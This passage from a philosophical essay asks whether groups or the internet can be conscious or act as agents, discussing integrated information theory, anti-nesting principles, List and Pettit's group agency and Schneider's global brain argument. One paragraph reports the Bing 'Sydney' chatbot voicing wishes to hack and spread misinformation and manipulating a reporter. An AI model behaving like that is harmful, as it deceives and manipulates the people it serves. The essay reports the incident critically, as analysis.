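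Neither argument is motivated by a wish to exclude groups, which is a clear advantage over Putnam's condition. But the argument from experience doesn't establish the whole postulate. I can tell by introspection that my experience leaves out the wall behind me, but not whether my neurons also contribute to the experience of some larger subject, because that experience wouldn't be mine. The argument about causes isn't conclusive either, because we can describe a soldier's step as part of both the soldier's walk and the army's advance without counting it twice.

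According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), earlier versions of integrated information theory lacked the exclusion postulate and allowed conscious systems to overlap partly or wholly. The postulate does not determine which level is conscious when two levels, such as single neurons and whole lobes of the brain, tie for the highest Φ.

Putnam's condition excludes the internet with its users permanently, whereas the postulate excludes it only while its Φ stays below that of a user's brain. Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, estimated Φ for traffic on one internet backbone link over six years. They took samples of 100 machines and recorded which ones sent data in each tenth of a second. The estimate rose over the period, although the sample size stayed the same. This doesn't show that the internet is catching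 up with a brain, because each sample included only 100 of the at least 200,000 machines in the data at a time, the measure was an approximation, and nobody can yet calculate Φ precisely for a real brain.

The postulate still has awkward consequences if a group's Φ can overtake that of its members. Engel and Malone imagine a future democracy whose citizens are in constant contact online. If its Φ exceeded theirs, all of them would become unconscious, even if their own Φ had not changed. Schwitzgebel sharpens the objection with the example of an election. With enough voters and ballot measures, organised in the right way, the electorate could integrate more information than a voter's brain. Since one quantity either exceeds another or doesn't, this would happen at an exact point. One more postal ballot could therefore end every voter's experience, though they would go on talking and reporting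 experiences as before.

An ordinary election would probably have far too little Φ. Tononi and Koch assign zero Φ to systems in which signals travel only forward, and ballots mostly travel one way, from the voter to the count. But the objection requires only that an electorate with enough feedback be possible, and Tononi and Koch accept something very similar. They predict that if a future device linked two talking brains closely enough, both individual minds would disappear and an "über-mind" would replace them. They see this as the reverse of a split brain, where they expect one mind to become two when traffic between the hemispheres falls below a critical level.

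The comparison with split-brain patients gives the principle only limited support. Cutting the connections between the hemispheres changes what a patient can do in ways psychologists can test. In Schwitzgebel's election, voters could notice no change, and an experimenter could find none by questioning them. Someone confident enough in the theory might accept this result, as people accept other surprising consequences of good theories, but the arguments for the principle are too weak to justify accepting such a result.

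Block's tiny people are also a problem for integrated information theory's exclusion postulate. Your brain overlaps with the brain of a crew member inside it, so the postulate implies that they can't both be conscious. Only the one with the higher Φ has experiences, which means that either you have none or a crew member who flies a spaceship has none. Schwitzgebel also notes that it's hard to see why the theory's defenders should find group experience absurd, since Tononi and Koch grant a trace of experience to a single light sensor with one bit of memory. Engel and Malone suggest weakening or dropping the postulate, which would allow a conscious group to have conscious members.

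### Kammerer's principle

Kammerer wanted a principle that would deny experience to the United States without taking it away from someone whose neurons have been replaced by tiny people. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, he proposes an exception that any functional theory of consciousness could add. Suppose that a whole has a functional property that would normally be enough for a certain conscious state. On his "Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle", the whole still lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role in its organisation that meets both of these conditions:

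- A: playing the role requires the part to have conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what it is, what it does or what it should do.
- B: if no part played a role of this kind, the whole would no longer have the functional property, or any other property that is enough for the conscious state.

Roughly, a group has no experience of its own if it behaves like a conscious being only because its members are thinking about it. Kammerer thinks this is true of the United States. Its citizens and officials have conscious thoughts about the country, and it couldn't do the things that made Schwitzgebel think it was conscious if simple computers replaced them or if they didn't know they formed a country. Tiny people in your brain wouldn't rule out your being conscious, because an ordinary neuron could do the same work without thinking about you. Antheads can be conscious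 for similar reasons.

The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Kammerer imagines that the tiny people decide to make you talk about a mathematical theorem too hard for any human to understand. He thinks you would keep your ordinary experiences, including hearing yourself speak, but would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. If they instead rewired your brain once and you could then discuss the theorem without their help, the thoughts would be your own. This distinction seems sensible, and it can't be made with either Putnam's condition or the exclusion postulate.

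The principle also avoids Schwitzgebel's reply to Chalmers, which compared citizens to the modules of a human mind. Officials have conscious thoughts about their country, unlike modules, which have none about the person they belong to.

### Schwitzgebel's reply to Kammerer

One of the three complaints in Schwitzgebel's reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, is that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups, including some that may already exist. Kammerer accepts this and counts it as an advantage. He allows that human beings might be part of a conscious group without knowing it. So the complaint isn't evidence that the principle is false, but it shows that the principle can't refute Schwitzgebel's more general claim about groups.

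The internet with its users may be one of the groups that Kammerer's principle doesn't exclude. Someone who shares a video about a failing bank is thinking about the bank, their savings and their friends, and needn't be thinking about the internet. Network engineers do think about it, or at least their part of it, but it isn't clear that any reasoning we might attribute to the whole depends on those thoughts. The principle is therefore a stronger objection to consciousness in a country, which its officials deliberately represent, than in a network whose users mostly ignore it.

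Schwitzgebel also doubts that citizens think about the same United States he does. He means the residents and their artefacts, perhaps including the air between them but not the land or the unharvested crops. Other people may mean the government or the territory. In the comments on *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*, Kammerer replied that if these were separate things, it would be surprising if Schwitzgebel's version acted coherently. That seems right, since an official can make plans for the country without deciding whether it includes the crops. The doubt is more serious for the internet, because people use its name for very different systems.

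The next objection is that a group's experience could stop and start for no good reason. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who manages video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of an ocean trench. On Monday he doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out but keeps working as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he realises that the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. By Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this motive. Arguably, his work depended on his thinking about the group only on Wednesday, so the group would lose its visual experience of the trench for that day, even though the feeds and everything the group did with them stayed the same.

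In response to an earlier version of the case, Kammerer argued that the worker's job depends on much more than one person's motives. Somebody created the post and built the machines, and had to think about the group to do so. The group would then have no experience of the trench on any of the four days. This removes the flicker from Leo's case, but not from a group that formed without anyone's knowledge, which Kammerer considers possible. Leo's thought on Wednesday could be the first that any member had about such a group.

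Kammerer could set a stricter standard for what counts as required. Leo did the same job on Monday without thinking about the group, so the thought was never strictly necessary. But Schwitzgebel argues that on a very strict standard the principle would exclude nothing. We can imagine replacing each American with a being that behaves identically but isn't conscious, because it is made up of even smaller people who consciously represent it. By Kammerer's own principle such beings are possible, so no citizen's conscious thought about the country is strictly required either. Schwitzgebel doesn't call the complaint decisive, because he expects every theory in this area to have some strange consequences. But it considerably weakens a principle whose main attraction is that it matches our intuitions.

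Schwitzgebel's last objection is that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it with a version of Occam's razor, on which we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. We don't think a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer explains what it does. Schwitzgebel replies that cells could in principle explain everything a person does, so a general rule of this kind would also cast doubt on human consciousness. If the rule applies only to explanations that appeal to other minds, it needs a separate justification. He adds that explanations at the level of the group are often simpler. For example, we can say that an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital. An account of every private's and general's motives would be vastly more complicated.

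Kammerer has a partial answer. The puppeteer has a mind and a cell doesn't, so it isn't arbitrary to treat them differently when counting minds. The larger problem is that under Kammerer's principle the other mind doesn't exist, whereas a rule about explanation can establish only whether we have reason to believe in it. In the blog discussion, he conceded that his answer to this objection was probably "not as convincing as one could wish".

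He also claims that anti-nesting principles are intuitive. A reader named Andrew described a discussion of both papers with about 25 philosophy students. Most rejected group minds, but none gave nesting as the reason, and they were unmoved when Andrew suggested it. One discussion is weak evidence, but it fits Block's view that something other than nesting makes group minds seem absurd.

### Can an access theorist adopt one of these principles?

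Putnam's condition has no support beyond the wish to exclude swarms. Kammerer's has a little, from cases like the puppet, and the exclusion postulate has the most. But an access theorist can't simply borrow the postulate, because it belongs to a theory incompatible with functionalism. Tononi and Koch hold that two systems can respond identically to every input even though only one is conscious. They also think silent neurons contribute to experience without broadcasting. An access theorist who ranked overlapping systems by Φ would be using a measure that has no role in explaining access.

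Access can nest, in that a system and its parts can both have it. When the FBI is aware of a fact, in List's sense, some of its agents usually are too, and neither's access prevents the other's. If experience consists in access, as Dennett holds, then experience must nest in the same way. Dennett could say instead that experience consists in access within a system that lacks conscious parts of the wrong sort, but that would be a different theory, and he would be conceding to the critics that Sufficiency, as the argument states it, is false.

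Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have more freedom to add a condition about parts, because they claim only that the actual laws of nature connect the workspace with experience. Experiments on binocular rivalry can't rule out such a condition, since nobody has run them on a subject made of people. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test a proposed condition by asking whether a conscious system could lose the required feature and stay conscious. On the most natural view, Block's colonist stays conscious after acquiring conscious parts, so a condition that excludes such parts fails the test. Kammerer's weaker principle is consistent with that example, but Leo's group is a harder case for it because the group broadcasts the same thing on all four days.

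Theorists who treat access only as evidence of experience can, without contradiction, consider whether a system has conscious parts. They calibrated their indicators on humans and other animals, none of which is known to have conscious parts, so they can reasonably trust those indicators less when a system consists largely of people.

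## What a group agent is, and whether the internet is one

A bank run set off by a viral video would count as the internet's own action only if the internet had aims that the run served. Philosophers who study collective action have an account of when a group has beliefs and aims beyond those of its members. They developed it for bodies such as courts and companies, but it also provides a way to test whether the internet has such beliefs and aims.

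### Beliefs, aims and action

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit define an agent by how it functions. An agent is a system that has

- representational states, or "beliefs", whose role is to depict the world as the system takes it to be;
- motivational states, or "desires", whose role is to depict the world as the system would like it to be;
- a capacity to act in pursuit of its desires and in line with its beliefs.

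A group agent is an organised collective, such as a firm, a court or a state, that meets this definition. The definition doesn't mention experience, and a robot can satisfy it. Even a thermostat arguably does, since it registers the actual temperature and acts to bring it to a target. List thinks we gain nothing by describing a thermostat as an agent, because a mechanical explanation is simpler.

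Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires agents to be flexible, which excludes some simple systems. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it only has to adjust to the sun's angle. Pettit compares it with a robot that stands fallen objects upright on a table. To right a bottle, the robot has to detect that it has fallen, move to it and adjust its grip to the bottle's size and shape. Although the robot has only one goal, Pettit counts it as an agent because it pursues that goal in many different situations.

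He applies the same test to people who act together. Suppose a child is drowning and nobody on the beach can reach her alone, so the bathers form a chain into the water and pull her out. This is joint action, because they share an intention and carry it out together, but the bathers are not a group agent. Nothing about the group's organisation determines what it would have done with a life raft, or on a hike with the child stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what such helpful individuals would have thought of. A church or a corporation has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, so there is usually a fact about how it would respond, even if some of its people were different.

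Some online crowds have even less unity than the bathers. An internet mob may, for example, cost someone their job over an offensive tweet. *Fragile Alliances and Moral Harm* argues that the participants in such a mob are closer to what the philosopher Iris Marion Young called a serial collective, meaning people who are connected by a common situation but don't form a group. The participants themselves assume that they belong to a moral community that is holding the offender to account. If the offender apologises, some may stop while others carry on, because the mob has no way of deciding whether the apology is enough.

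Pettit adds a condition for human groups, which is that members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. A hive of bees can behave like a single agent because each bee follows more or less automatic dispositions, but he assumes that people can't form a group agent this way. Members needn't go along willingly. A worker who would starve without the job can still be a member of the company, provided she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does. People who forward a joke online usually aren't knowingly contributing to what a group does.

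### Do group agents exist?

List takes statements like "the company believes" more literally than a sceptic, who might say they are only a convenient way of talking about the company's managers. He appeals to the practice of social science, where some of our best theories attribute beliefs and desires to groups. Economists, for example, explain how a firm behaves in a market by treating it as a single rational agent. These theories presuppose that group agents exist. List thinks we should accept what our best theories presuppose unless we find a good reason not to, so we should accept, at least provisionally, that group agents exist.

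The argument gives little support to the claim that the internet is an agent. Its first premise is about which theories succeed, and it's hard to think of a successful theory that attributes beliefs and desires to the internet as a whole. Accounts of routing refer instead to the separate networks and their operators.

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, doubts that the argument works even for firms. People apply the word "jade" to two different minerals, and Rupert suspects that "belief" may likewise refer to one kind of state in economics and another in psychology. A human belief is closely connected with perception, memory, fear and inference, and it helps to produce behaviour that companies don't show, such as posting dating profiles and putting babies down for naps. List therefore needs a definition of belief detailed enough to help explain human behaviour, but not so detailed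 that companies fail to meet it. Rupert finds the belief-desire definition too schematic to show that such a definition exists.

He accepts that the states of groups might matter a great deal to social science. So a company could have something that guides its conduct much as a belief would, without having the kind of state that psychologists study in people. This makes it riskier to infer anything about a group's mind from our own, but we can still ask whether the internet is organised to act.

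### The discursive dilemma

If a group always believed whatever most of its members believed, there would be little reason to think it had a mind of its own. Pettit's best-known argument is that such a group would sometimes contradict itself.

Suppose a committee of three engineers has to decide whether a network should adopt a new protocol. They agree that it should do so if, and only if, the protocol is secure (p), affordable (q) and compatible with existing equipment (r). Their opinions follow a pattern that Pettit described in 2003 and that Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, reproduces:

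| | p: secure | q: affordable | r: compatible | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's judgments are consistent, but the committee's majority judgments conflict. By two votes to one on each point, the committee finds the protocol secure, affordable and compatible, yet it unanimously denies that the protocol is all three. It can't act on these judgments, because its findings on the three points support adopting the protocol while its verdict is against it. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority of its members on every issue can't be sure of being consistent.

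A cleverer voting system won't remove the difficulty. As Moen explains, List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when the propositions are logically connected, no method of combining the members' views can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for any combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are consistent and complete.
- Collective rationality: the group's resulting views are always consistent and complete.
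- Anonymity: every member's views have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and does so in the same way for every proposition.

A group therefore has to relax at least one of these conditions. It could require more than a simple majority. With k propositions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The engineers vote on four propositions, so they would need more than three quarters, which means unanimity in a committee of three. The committee would then reject the protocol but have no view on whether it was secure, affordable or compatible. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, so that the group's view on one question can depend on its answers to others.

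Pettit suggests doing this with a straw-vote procedure:

1. The members vote on an issue.
2. They check the result against their earlier votes.
3. If it is consistent with those votes, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They resolve the conflict by rejecting at least one of those votes.

The engineers vote on p, q and r in turn and adopt all three, but then they reject the conjunction. The four results are inconsistent, and dropping any one of them would remove the conflict. To notice the conflict, the engineers have to keep track of what the committee has already decided, which is why Pettit has argued elsewhere that group agents must be aware of their own beliefs.

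Suppose the engineers choose to stand by their first three votes. The committee then holds that the protocol is secure, affordable and compatible, and adopts it, even though every member voted against the claim that it is all three. The committee therefore holds a view that none of its members holds. Engineer A, for example, can say on the committee's behalf that the protocol meets all the requirements while privately thinking that the old equipment won't run it.

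If they reject r instead, the committee ends up with A's opinions. There are eight consistent combinations of answers, and three of them each match one engineer's views. But all eight contradict the majority on at least one question, because the majority's answers are inconsistent with each other. This is enough to support Pettit's conclusion that a group can't simply take its views from its members' votes and has to form them as it goes along.

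### Strategic voting

Moen objects that this argument depends on members voting sincerely. In his example, a committee will give a junior academic tenure if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both. Another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. If the committee votes on each quality separately and uses the results to decide on tenure, honest voting gives her tenure because each quality passes by two votes to one.

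But the last two members both think she shouldn't get it. If they care most about the outcome, each has a reason to vote that she lacks the one quality they believe she has. If both do this, the committee finds that she is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher, though a majority believes she is a good researcher and a different majority believes she is a good teacher.

Moen shows that letting the committee vote on the conclusion first doesn't prevent this. Members who care mainly about the outcome can then vote honestly and still block tenure, while members who care more about the reasons will misreport their view of the conclusion. With either rule, the result depends on what the members want. Moen therefore thinks their preferences explain the committee's decision, and that a group mind adds nothing to the explanation. He takes the same view of deliberative methods like the straw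 vote, where he sees the discussion about which result to drop as bargaining between individuals.

This is a serious objection to List's argument, which relies on group agents being useful in explanation. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some groups satisfy his definition, because a committee whose members vote strategically can still record a consistent set of judgments and act on them. Moen also assumes that voters know how the others will vote, which is often untrue in a large organisation.

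The dispute matters less for the internet. Moen and the realists disagree about groups that have a procedure for settling what the group thinks, and internet users have no such procedure.

### Testing the internet and its parts

Pettit thinks a human group needs an authorised voice, meaning a person or procedure whose statements the members accept as settling what the group believes and intends. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who thought a single spokesperson or a majority vote could play this role. The voice gives the group its attitudes by announcing them, rather than reporting attitudes the group already had. A company that promises a refund therefore can't later excuse itself by saying it was mistaken about its intentions.

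The group also needs a way to correct inconsistencies, and there must be a fact about how it would change its attitudes in new circumstances. The table applies these requirements to systems that people might mean by "the internet", and to three organisations that operate within it.

| System | Authorised voice | Way of correcting inconsistency | Fact about how the whole would update |
|---|---|---|---|
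| The bare network | None | None for the whole; each router keeps its own table | Only for routes, one router at a time |
| The web | None | Only within particular programs and databases | Only for particular programs |
| The internet with its users | None | None for the whole | Only through what its members would do |
| A standards body | Published standards | Review, and new standards that replace old ones | Yes, on technical matters |
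| A platform company | Its board and executives | Managers can overrule conflicting policies | Yes |
| An online encyclopedia's community | Partial; agreed policies and some articles | Partial; discussion among editors | Partial |

The lack of a voice doesn't count against the bare network or the web in the same way, because neither includes any people, and a robot can be an agent without a spokesperson. To be agents, they would still need beliefs and aims of their own. The bare network comes closer to this than one might expect, since it keeps delivering packets despite many different faults, a little like the robot that can handle different bottles. But each operator runs its routers for its own purposes, and the routers have no shared procedure for finding and removing outdated routes.

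On the web, one program may plan deliveries using a page that lists a bridge as closed, while another uses an old map that shows it open. Each program might qualify as an agent under List's definition. But their disagreement is no more a self-contradiction than one between two strangers, because no single system holds both beliefs.

The internet's users don't give it the organisation it lacks. If the largest social network closed tomorrow, we could predict that many people would move to rival services and that the rivals would buy more servers, but we would be reasoning about those people and companies, just as we would about the bathers on the beach. And nobody could make a promise on behalf of the internet, because its users haven't authorised anyone to speak for them all.

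Organisations that operate online are much better candidates for group agency. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards after its working groups reach "rough consensus". A participant who argued against a standard can still truthfully say that the organisation recommends it. If someone finds a security flaw, the participants have a recognised way to revise the text. But network operators are free to ignore the recommendation, so it expresses the organisation's view about how the Internet should work rather than a view held by the Internet.

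A platform company is the clearest case of a group agent. Its executives can announce that it will remove false claims about a failing bank, instruct the staff to do so, and resolve any conflict with its policy on free expression. Customers and courts can hold the company to what it said. Its hundreds of millions of users are not part of the agent, because they accept its terms of service but don't act in its name when they upload a video.

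Wikipedia is a harder case. According to The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the philosopher Deborah Perron Tollefsen concluded that a mature article might be the testimony of a group, if it represents the consensus of many editors and reflects the community's norms. She thought other articles were better understood as the testimony of their main authors. Tollefsen called Wikipedia "an immature epistemic agent" and compared its claims to a child's testimony. That seems to fit how the community handles contradictions. Editors who notice that two articles contradict each other can discuss and fix the problem, but a contradiction nobody notices may last for years. The straw-vote procedure would require checking each change against the rest of the encyclopedia, and no editor has to do that.

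The internet with its users contains many group agents, but they don't necessarily form a larger one. Companies, clubs and government offices can share a street without together forming an agent with its own beliefs. The internet's members interact far more than neighbours on a street, but they would also need a way to settle what they think and do as a group. They could create such a method for a limited purpose. If all network operators agreed to let one council decide how to route traffic in an emergency, the operators and the council might together become a group agent. It would have views about cables and traffic, but not about unrelated matters such as whether a bank was sound.

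### Schneider's global brain argument

Pettit's requirements suit groups that people organise deliberately. An agent might also emerge from interactions that nobody planned. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that something of this kind may be happening already. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people, cloud platforms and AI systems are coming to form worldwide networks that evolve goals and act on them. The article developed out of lectures she gave in 2024 and appeared in January 2026. Its argument has four premises:

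1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". It may outdo humans in every respect, or it may be a "savant", with abilities far beyond ours and also serious deficits.
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain, which has an integrated presence across the internet, adapts as a whole, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of this system, which means that they supply it with information and also receive feedback from it. A camera that only transmits pictures of a beach is a node but not a dynamical one.
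4. If the first three premises are true, the people connected in this way are part of a global brain.

It follows that connected people become part of a global brain. Schneider considers the first premise true because language models are already savants, and the third because social media already place people in feedback loops. She is unsure about the second. Governments may be running "shadow megasystems" that secretly draw on public networks, so outsiders can't tell how far the integration has gone. If the premise isn't true yet, she expects it to be within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

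Schneider does not claim that a global brain would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness, and she recommends a "wait and see" approach to consciousness in AI. By contrast, Beigi and Heylighen describe online discussion as a form of global consciousness. Schneider also isn't committed to the idea that the entire internet will become one intelligence. She calls today's internet "a hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs" and expects one or more global brains to develop within it. The internet as a whole therefore needn't be a single agent, even if she is right.

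Her definition also allows for a global brain with no goals of its own. She distinguishes an autonomous global brain, which makes decisions and pursues its own goals, from a "leashed in" one, which an organisation controls. If Google's services became a leashed-in global brain, all four premises could be true while Google remained the only agent. The argument supports agency in the network itself only if the global brain is autonomous.

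Schneider's evidence for that possibility is indirect. She describes how Google's search, email, maps and other services share data and language models and adapt to one another, and estimates that Google handles about 92% of search engine activity. This is good evidence of integration, but she also says that centralised goals and decisions guide it, and these are Google's. Her account of social media is similar. A platform learns what holds a user's attention and shows them more of it, which changes what they do next, but the company runs this feedback loop for profit.

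Other examples involve AI systems whose behaviour surprised their makers. In 2023 a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, calling itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation, and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek began stockpiling objects to gain an advantage. Sydney was a single system, and Microsoft was able to change its behaviour. The game is more relevant because several programs were interacting, but the researchers had set the goal of winning, and the programs developed a way to achieve it.

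Schneider infers that thousands of AI systems from competing companies could surprise us much more, and that no single company or government could control the result. The warning is reasonable, but a system can behave unexpectedly without pursuing a goal. A stock market can crash because of how traders react to one another, without a crash being its goal. Schneider's own examples of complex adaptive systems include economies, which adapt and organise themselves without obviously being agents.

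She uses "agential" in a sense from AI safety and cybersecurity that doesn't require beliefs or desires. But for List, beliefs and desires are just states with the right functions, so a network that framed goals and adjusted its actions to achieve them would probably count as an agent on his definition too.

However, it would not be the kind of group agent Pettit describes, because its human members wouldn't need to know they belonged to it. Schneider thinks people may not even know how many global brains they are connected to. Such a network would be more like a hive of bees. Pettit rules out hives of people because we regard whatever we contribute to a group's purpose as our own action, for which others can hold us responsible. But someone can deliberately click on a video, and be responsible for the click, while a program uses it for a purpose they know nothing about. So Pettit's assumption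 doesn't clearly exclude Schneider's case.

Schneider's "network identification problem" is a more practical difficulty. Several AI networks can use the same app for different purposes, and even specialists may be unable to tell where one network ends and another begins. There could still be a single system, because a system can have boundaries that people fail to find. But anyone who attributes a goal to a global brain has to say which network has it, or nobody can check the claim.

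Better evidence would be a goal that persisted even though none of the organisations involved had it. Suppose the recommendation programs of several competing companies all steered users towards the same kind of content, and when each company tried to stop this, the programs together kept finding new ways to do it, including ways that depended on information passing between the companies. If attributing the goal to the network predicted these changes better than looking at each company and program separately, it would have the kind of explanatory value that List thinks supports belief in group agents. None of Schneider's examples has this pattern.

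## Whether a group's access to information amounts to experience

A platform company counts as a group agent on List's definition, but that doesn't mean it feels like anything to be the company. List argues that group agents can be aware of many things while having little or no experience.

### Awareness and bridge principles

A group is aware of something, in List's functional sense, if the group explicitly believes it and can retrieve and report that belief. Groups can also pay attention, as when an organisation responds to a scandal by drawing up a new code of conduct. They also have something like perception, which works through their members and procedures and picks up only some features of the world. For example, a railway company that surveys only its passengers will learn about late trains, but not about former passengers who now drive.

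These are all facts about what a group does with information. List thinks experience is a further matter, because we can describe without contradiction a being that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. List takes this to show that a complete account of how something functions leaves open whether it has experiences, without suggesting that zombies exist.

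To settle the question, we would need what List calls a psycho-physical bridge principle, which specifies the conditions a system must meet to have experience. The principle might give sufficient conditions, necessary ones or both, or it might make experience a matter of degree. Some materialists think the correct principle would be a necessary truth, like those of mathematics. Chalmers thinks it would be a law of nature that could have been different. List goes through several candidates:

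| Experience goes with | Groups that would have it | List's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Agency or cognition | All group agents | Simple robots and perhaps thermostats would have it too |
| Agency or cognition above some level of complexity | Possibly some | Any threshold risks being ad hoc |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Any group organised to have them | Most animals would probably lack experience |
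| A living brain like a mammal's | None, except perhaps one that simulated a brain | A comatose patient has a living brain |
| Synchronised activity in such a brain | None | People lose consciousness in seizures, when activity is highly synchronised |
| Any processing of information | All | It doesn't explain why experience is unified |
| A global workspace | Any group that has one | It may be a condition for access only |
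| Integrated information | Almost none to a significant degree | The theory is still controversial |

List grants that workspace theory permits group experience, since a group would only need a workspace that combined information from several sources and redistributed it in the right way. But he doubts that the theory is about experience, drawing on Chalmers's complaint that it doesn't explain why information in the workspace is experienced. List suspects that the theory gives conditions for access, which count as conditions for experience only by stipulation.

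The complaint is fair if a theory of consciousness has to explain experience, but a bridge principle can be true without explaining anything. If Chalmers is right that the correct principle is a basic law, it will specify which systems have experience but not why, and the workspace principle could be that law. Integrated information theory, which List prefers, has the same difficulty. Tononi and Koch identify an experience with a certain structure of causes and effects, and one can ask why that structure should feel like anything. So the choice between the two theories has to depend on the evidence for each.

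### Can a group have beliefs without experience?

Pettit developed the theory of group agents with List, but he connects awareness and experience more closely than List does. In his 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated", he calls a reasoning group's awareness of its own beliefs "coawareness", and he thinks this awareness is enough for there to be something it is like for the group to hold those beliefs.

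List could easily accept that reasoning requires a group to keep track of its beliefs, but it is harder to see why this should involve experience. A program could store the engineering committee's decisions, compare each new vote with them and alert the members to any conflict. The committee would then have the awareness it needs to reason, but nothing about the program suggests that being the committee would feel like anything.

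It isn't clear how much experience Pettit means to attribute to groups. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, notes that Pettit wants a kind of group consciousness that is interesting to philosophers but not too "challenging and mysterious". If "like something" means only that a belief plays a different role in the group's reasoning once the group is aware of it, Pettit and List may not disagree. If it means that the belief has a felt quality, Pettit needs a bridge principle connecting coawareness to felt quality.

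Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that a group without experience can't have beliefs in the first place. They begin with the near-truism that to believe something is to take it to be true, or to "endorse" it. They then ask what a person who endorses a claim has that someone who merely represents it lacks, and reject three answers:

- Representing the world as being a certain way isn't enough. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, but people who know the trick don't believe that they are.
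- Being ready to draw conclusions isn't enough either, because people also work out the consequences of claims they have assumed for the sake of argument.
- Nor is acting as if the claim were true. A military commander with no reliable reports may assume that the enemy has taken a nearby hill, and move his troops accordingly, without having any settled view about where the enemy is.

Overgaard and Salice think that each case lacks a disposition to judge consciously that the claim is true. If a woman who is awake and thinking clearly considers a claim carefully and it still doesn't seem true to her, she doesn't believe it. They compare this with a native speaker's knowledge of grammar. English speakers can hear that "Many times have I told him" is correct, and something in their minds may represent the rule for putting the verb before the subject. But most of them can't say what the rule is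 when asked, and unlike a grammarian, they don't believe it.

A group has a belief only if the group itself, and not just its members, is disposed to make the corresponding conscious judgment. Overgaard and Salice imagine a man, Jack, who is partly made of tiny people. Some of them can consciously judge something that is represented in Jack only unconsciously, but this doesn't make it one of Jack's beliefs. By the same reasoning, a company that has no conscious experience has no beliefs, even if its directors do.

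List could reply that a company's judgments are conscious in the access sense, and that this is all belief requires. Overgaard and Salice mainly answer that access is only a readiness for use. While Jack looks for a beer in the fridge, his belief that penguins live at the South Pole may be ready for use, but he isn't thinking about penguins. He still isn't if "accessing" the belief just means that some further state becomes ready for use. Overgaard and Salice conclude that actually thinking about something requires experience as well as access. They also suggest, more tentatively, as Block does, that a system with no experience at all can't have access consciousness either.

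This shows that being ready for use differs from being in use, but it doesn't show that use requires experience. A board that cancels an order and gives the rising price of steel as its reason has used that information. Overgaard and Salice could still say that nothing seems true to the board in the sense that matters for belief. They would probably be right about that, but List denies that something must seem true to a group for the group to believe it.

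Their argument is a bigger problem for anyone who says that groups have their own special kind of belief. If the standard for belief is loose enough to include a company's states, it may also include an English speaker's unconscious grasp of grammar, and then calling only the company's state a belief is chauvinistic. List can avoid this by requiring beliefs to be available for report and for reasoning on many subjects. A company's official view on steel prices meets that requirement, but a native speaker's grasp of the rule about verbs doesn't.

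Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that groups lack experience. People who are sure that companies have beliefs could use it to conclude that companies have experiences, and Overgaard and Salice suggest that defenders of group minds might do better to draw that conclusion. Those who are sure that companies feel nothing could say instead that companies have states that work somewhat like beliefs, which is probably all economists need.

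Dennett equates experience with access. He denies that any further question about experience remains, and thinks the idea of a zombie only seems coherent. List sets this view aside because he thinks it doesn't adequately address what an experience is like. That states the disagreement without resolving it, so List's case against group experience applies only if there is a further question. If Dennett is right, a company has whatever consciousness its access to information gives it. But calling the company conscious would then add nothing to a full description of how it works, which makes the conclusion less startling.

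### How to calculate Φ

List's case against group experience relies on integrated information theory, whose measure Φ represents the unity of experience in physical terms. Someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON", for example, has a single experience of the whole word, which is more than an experience of "HONEY" on the left plus one of "MOON" on the right.

List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a system consists of units that are each on or off, and a rule determines every unit's next state from the present states of the units. To calculate Φ:

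1. Divide the units into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix the present states of the units in A and set those in B at random, with every combination equally likely.
3. Measure how uncertain the next state of A is, in bits, and average the result over all the states that A could start in. This is EI(B→A), the influence of B on A.
4. Do the same in the other direction to get EI(A→B), and add the two figures.
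5. Divide the sum by the number of units in the smaller part.
6. Repeat for every possible division, and find the one with the lowest result in step 5. Φ is the sum from step 4 for that division.

Step 5 keeps the calculation from favouring very uneven divisions, such as one that separates a single unit from a million others.

The first system has four units, numbered 1 to 4. Units 1 and 2 swap states at every step, and so do units 3 and 4. If we divide the system into these two pairs, setting the states of one pair at random has no effect on the other. The influence in each direction is 0, so Φ = 0. The units within each pair affect each other, but the two pairs are separate systems.

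In the second system, the units form a ring. At every step, unit 2 takes the state of unit 1, unit 3 takes that of unit 2, unit 4 takes that of unit 3, and unit 1 takes that of unit 4. There are seven ways to divide the ring:

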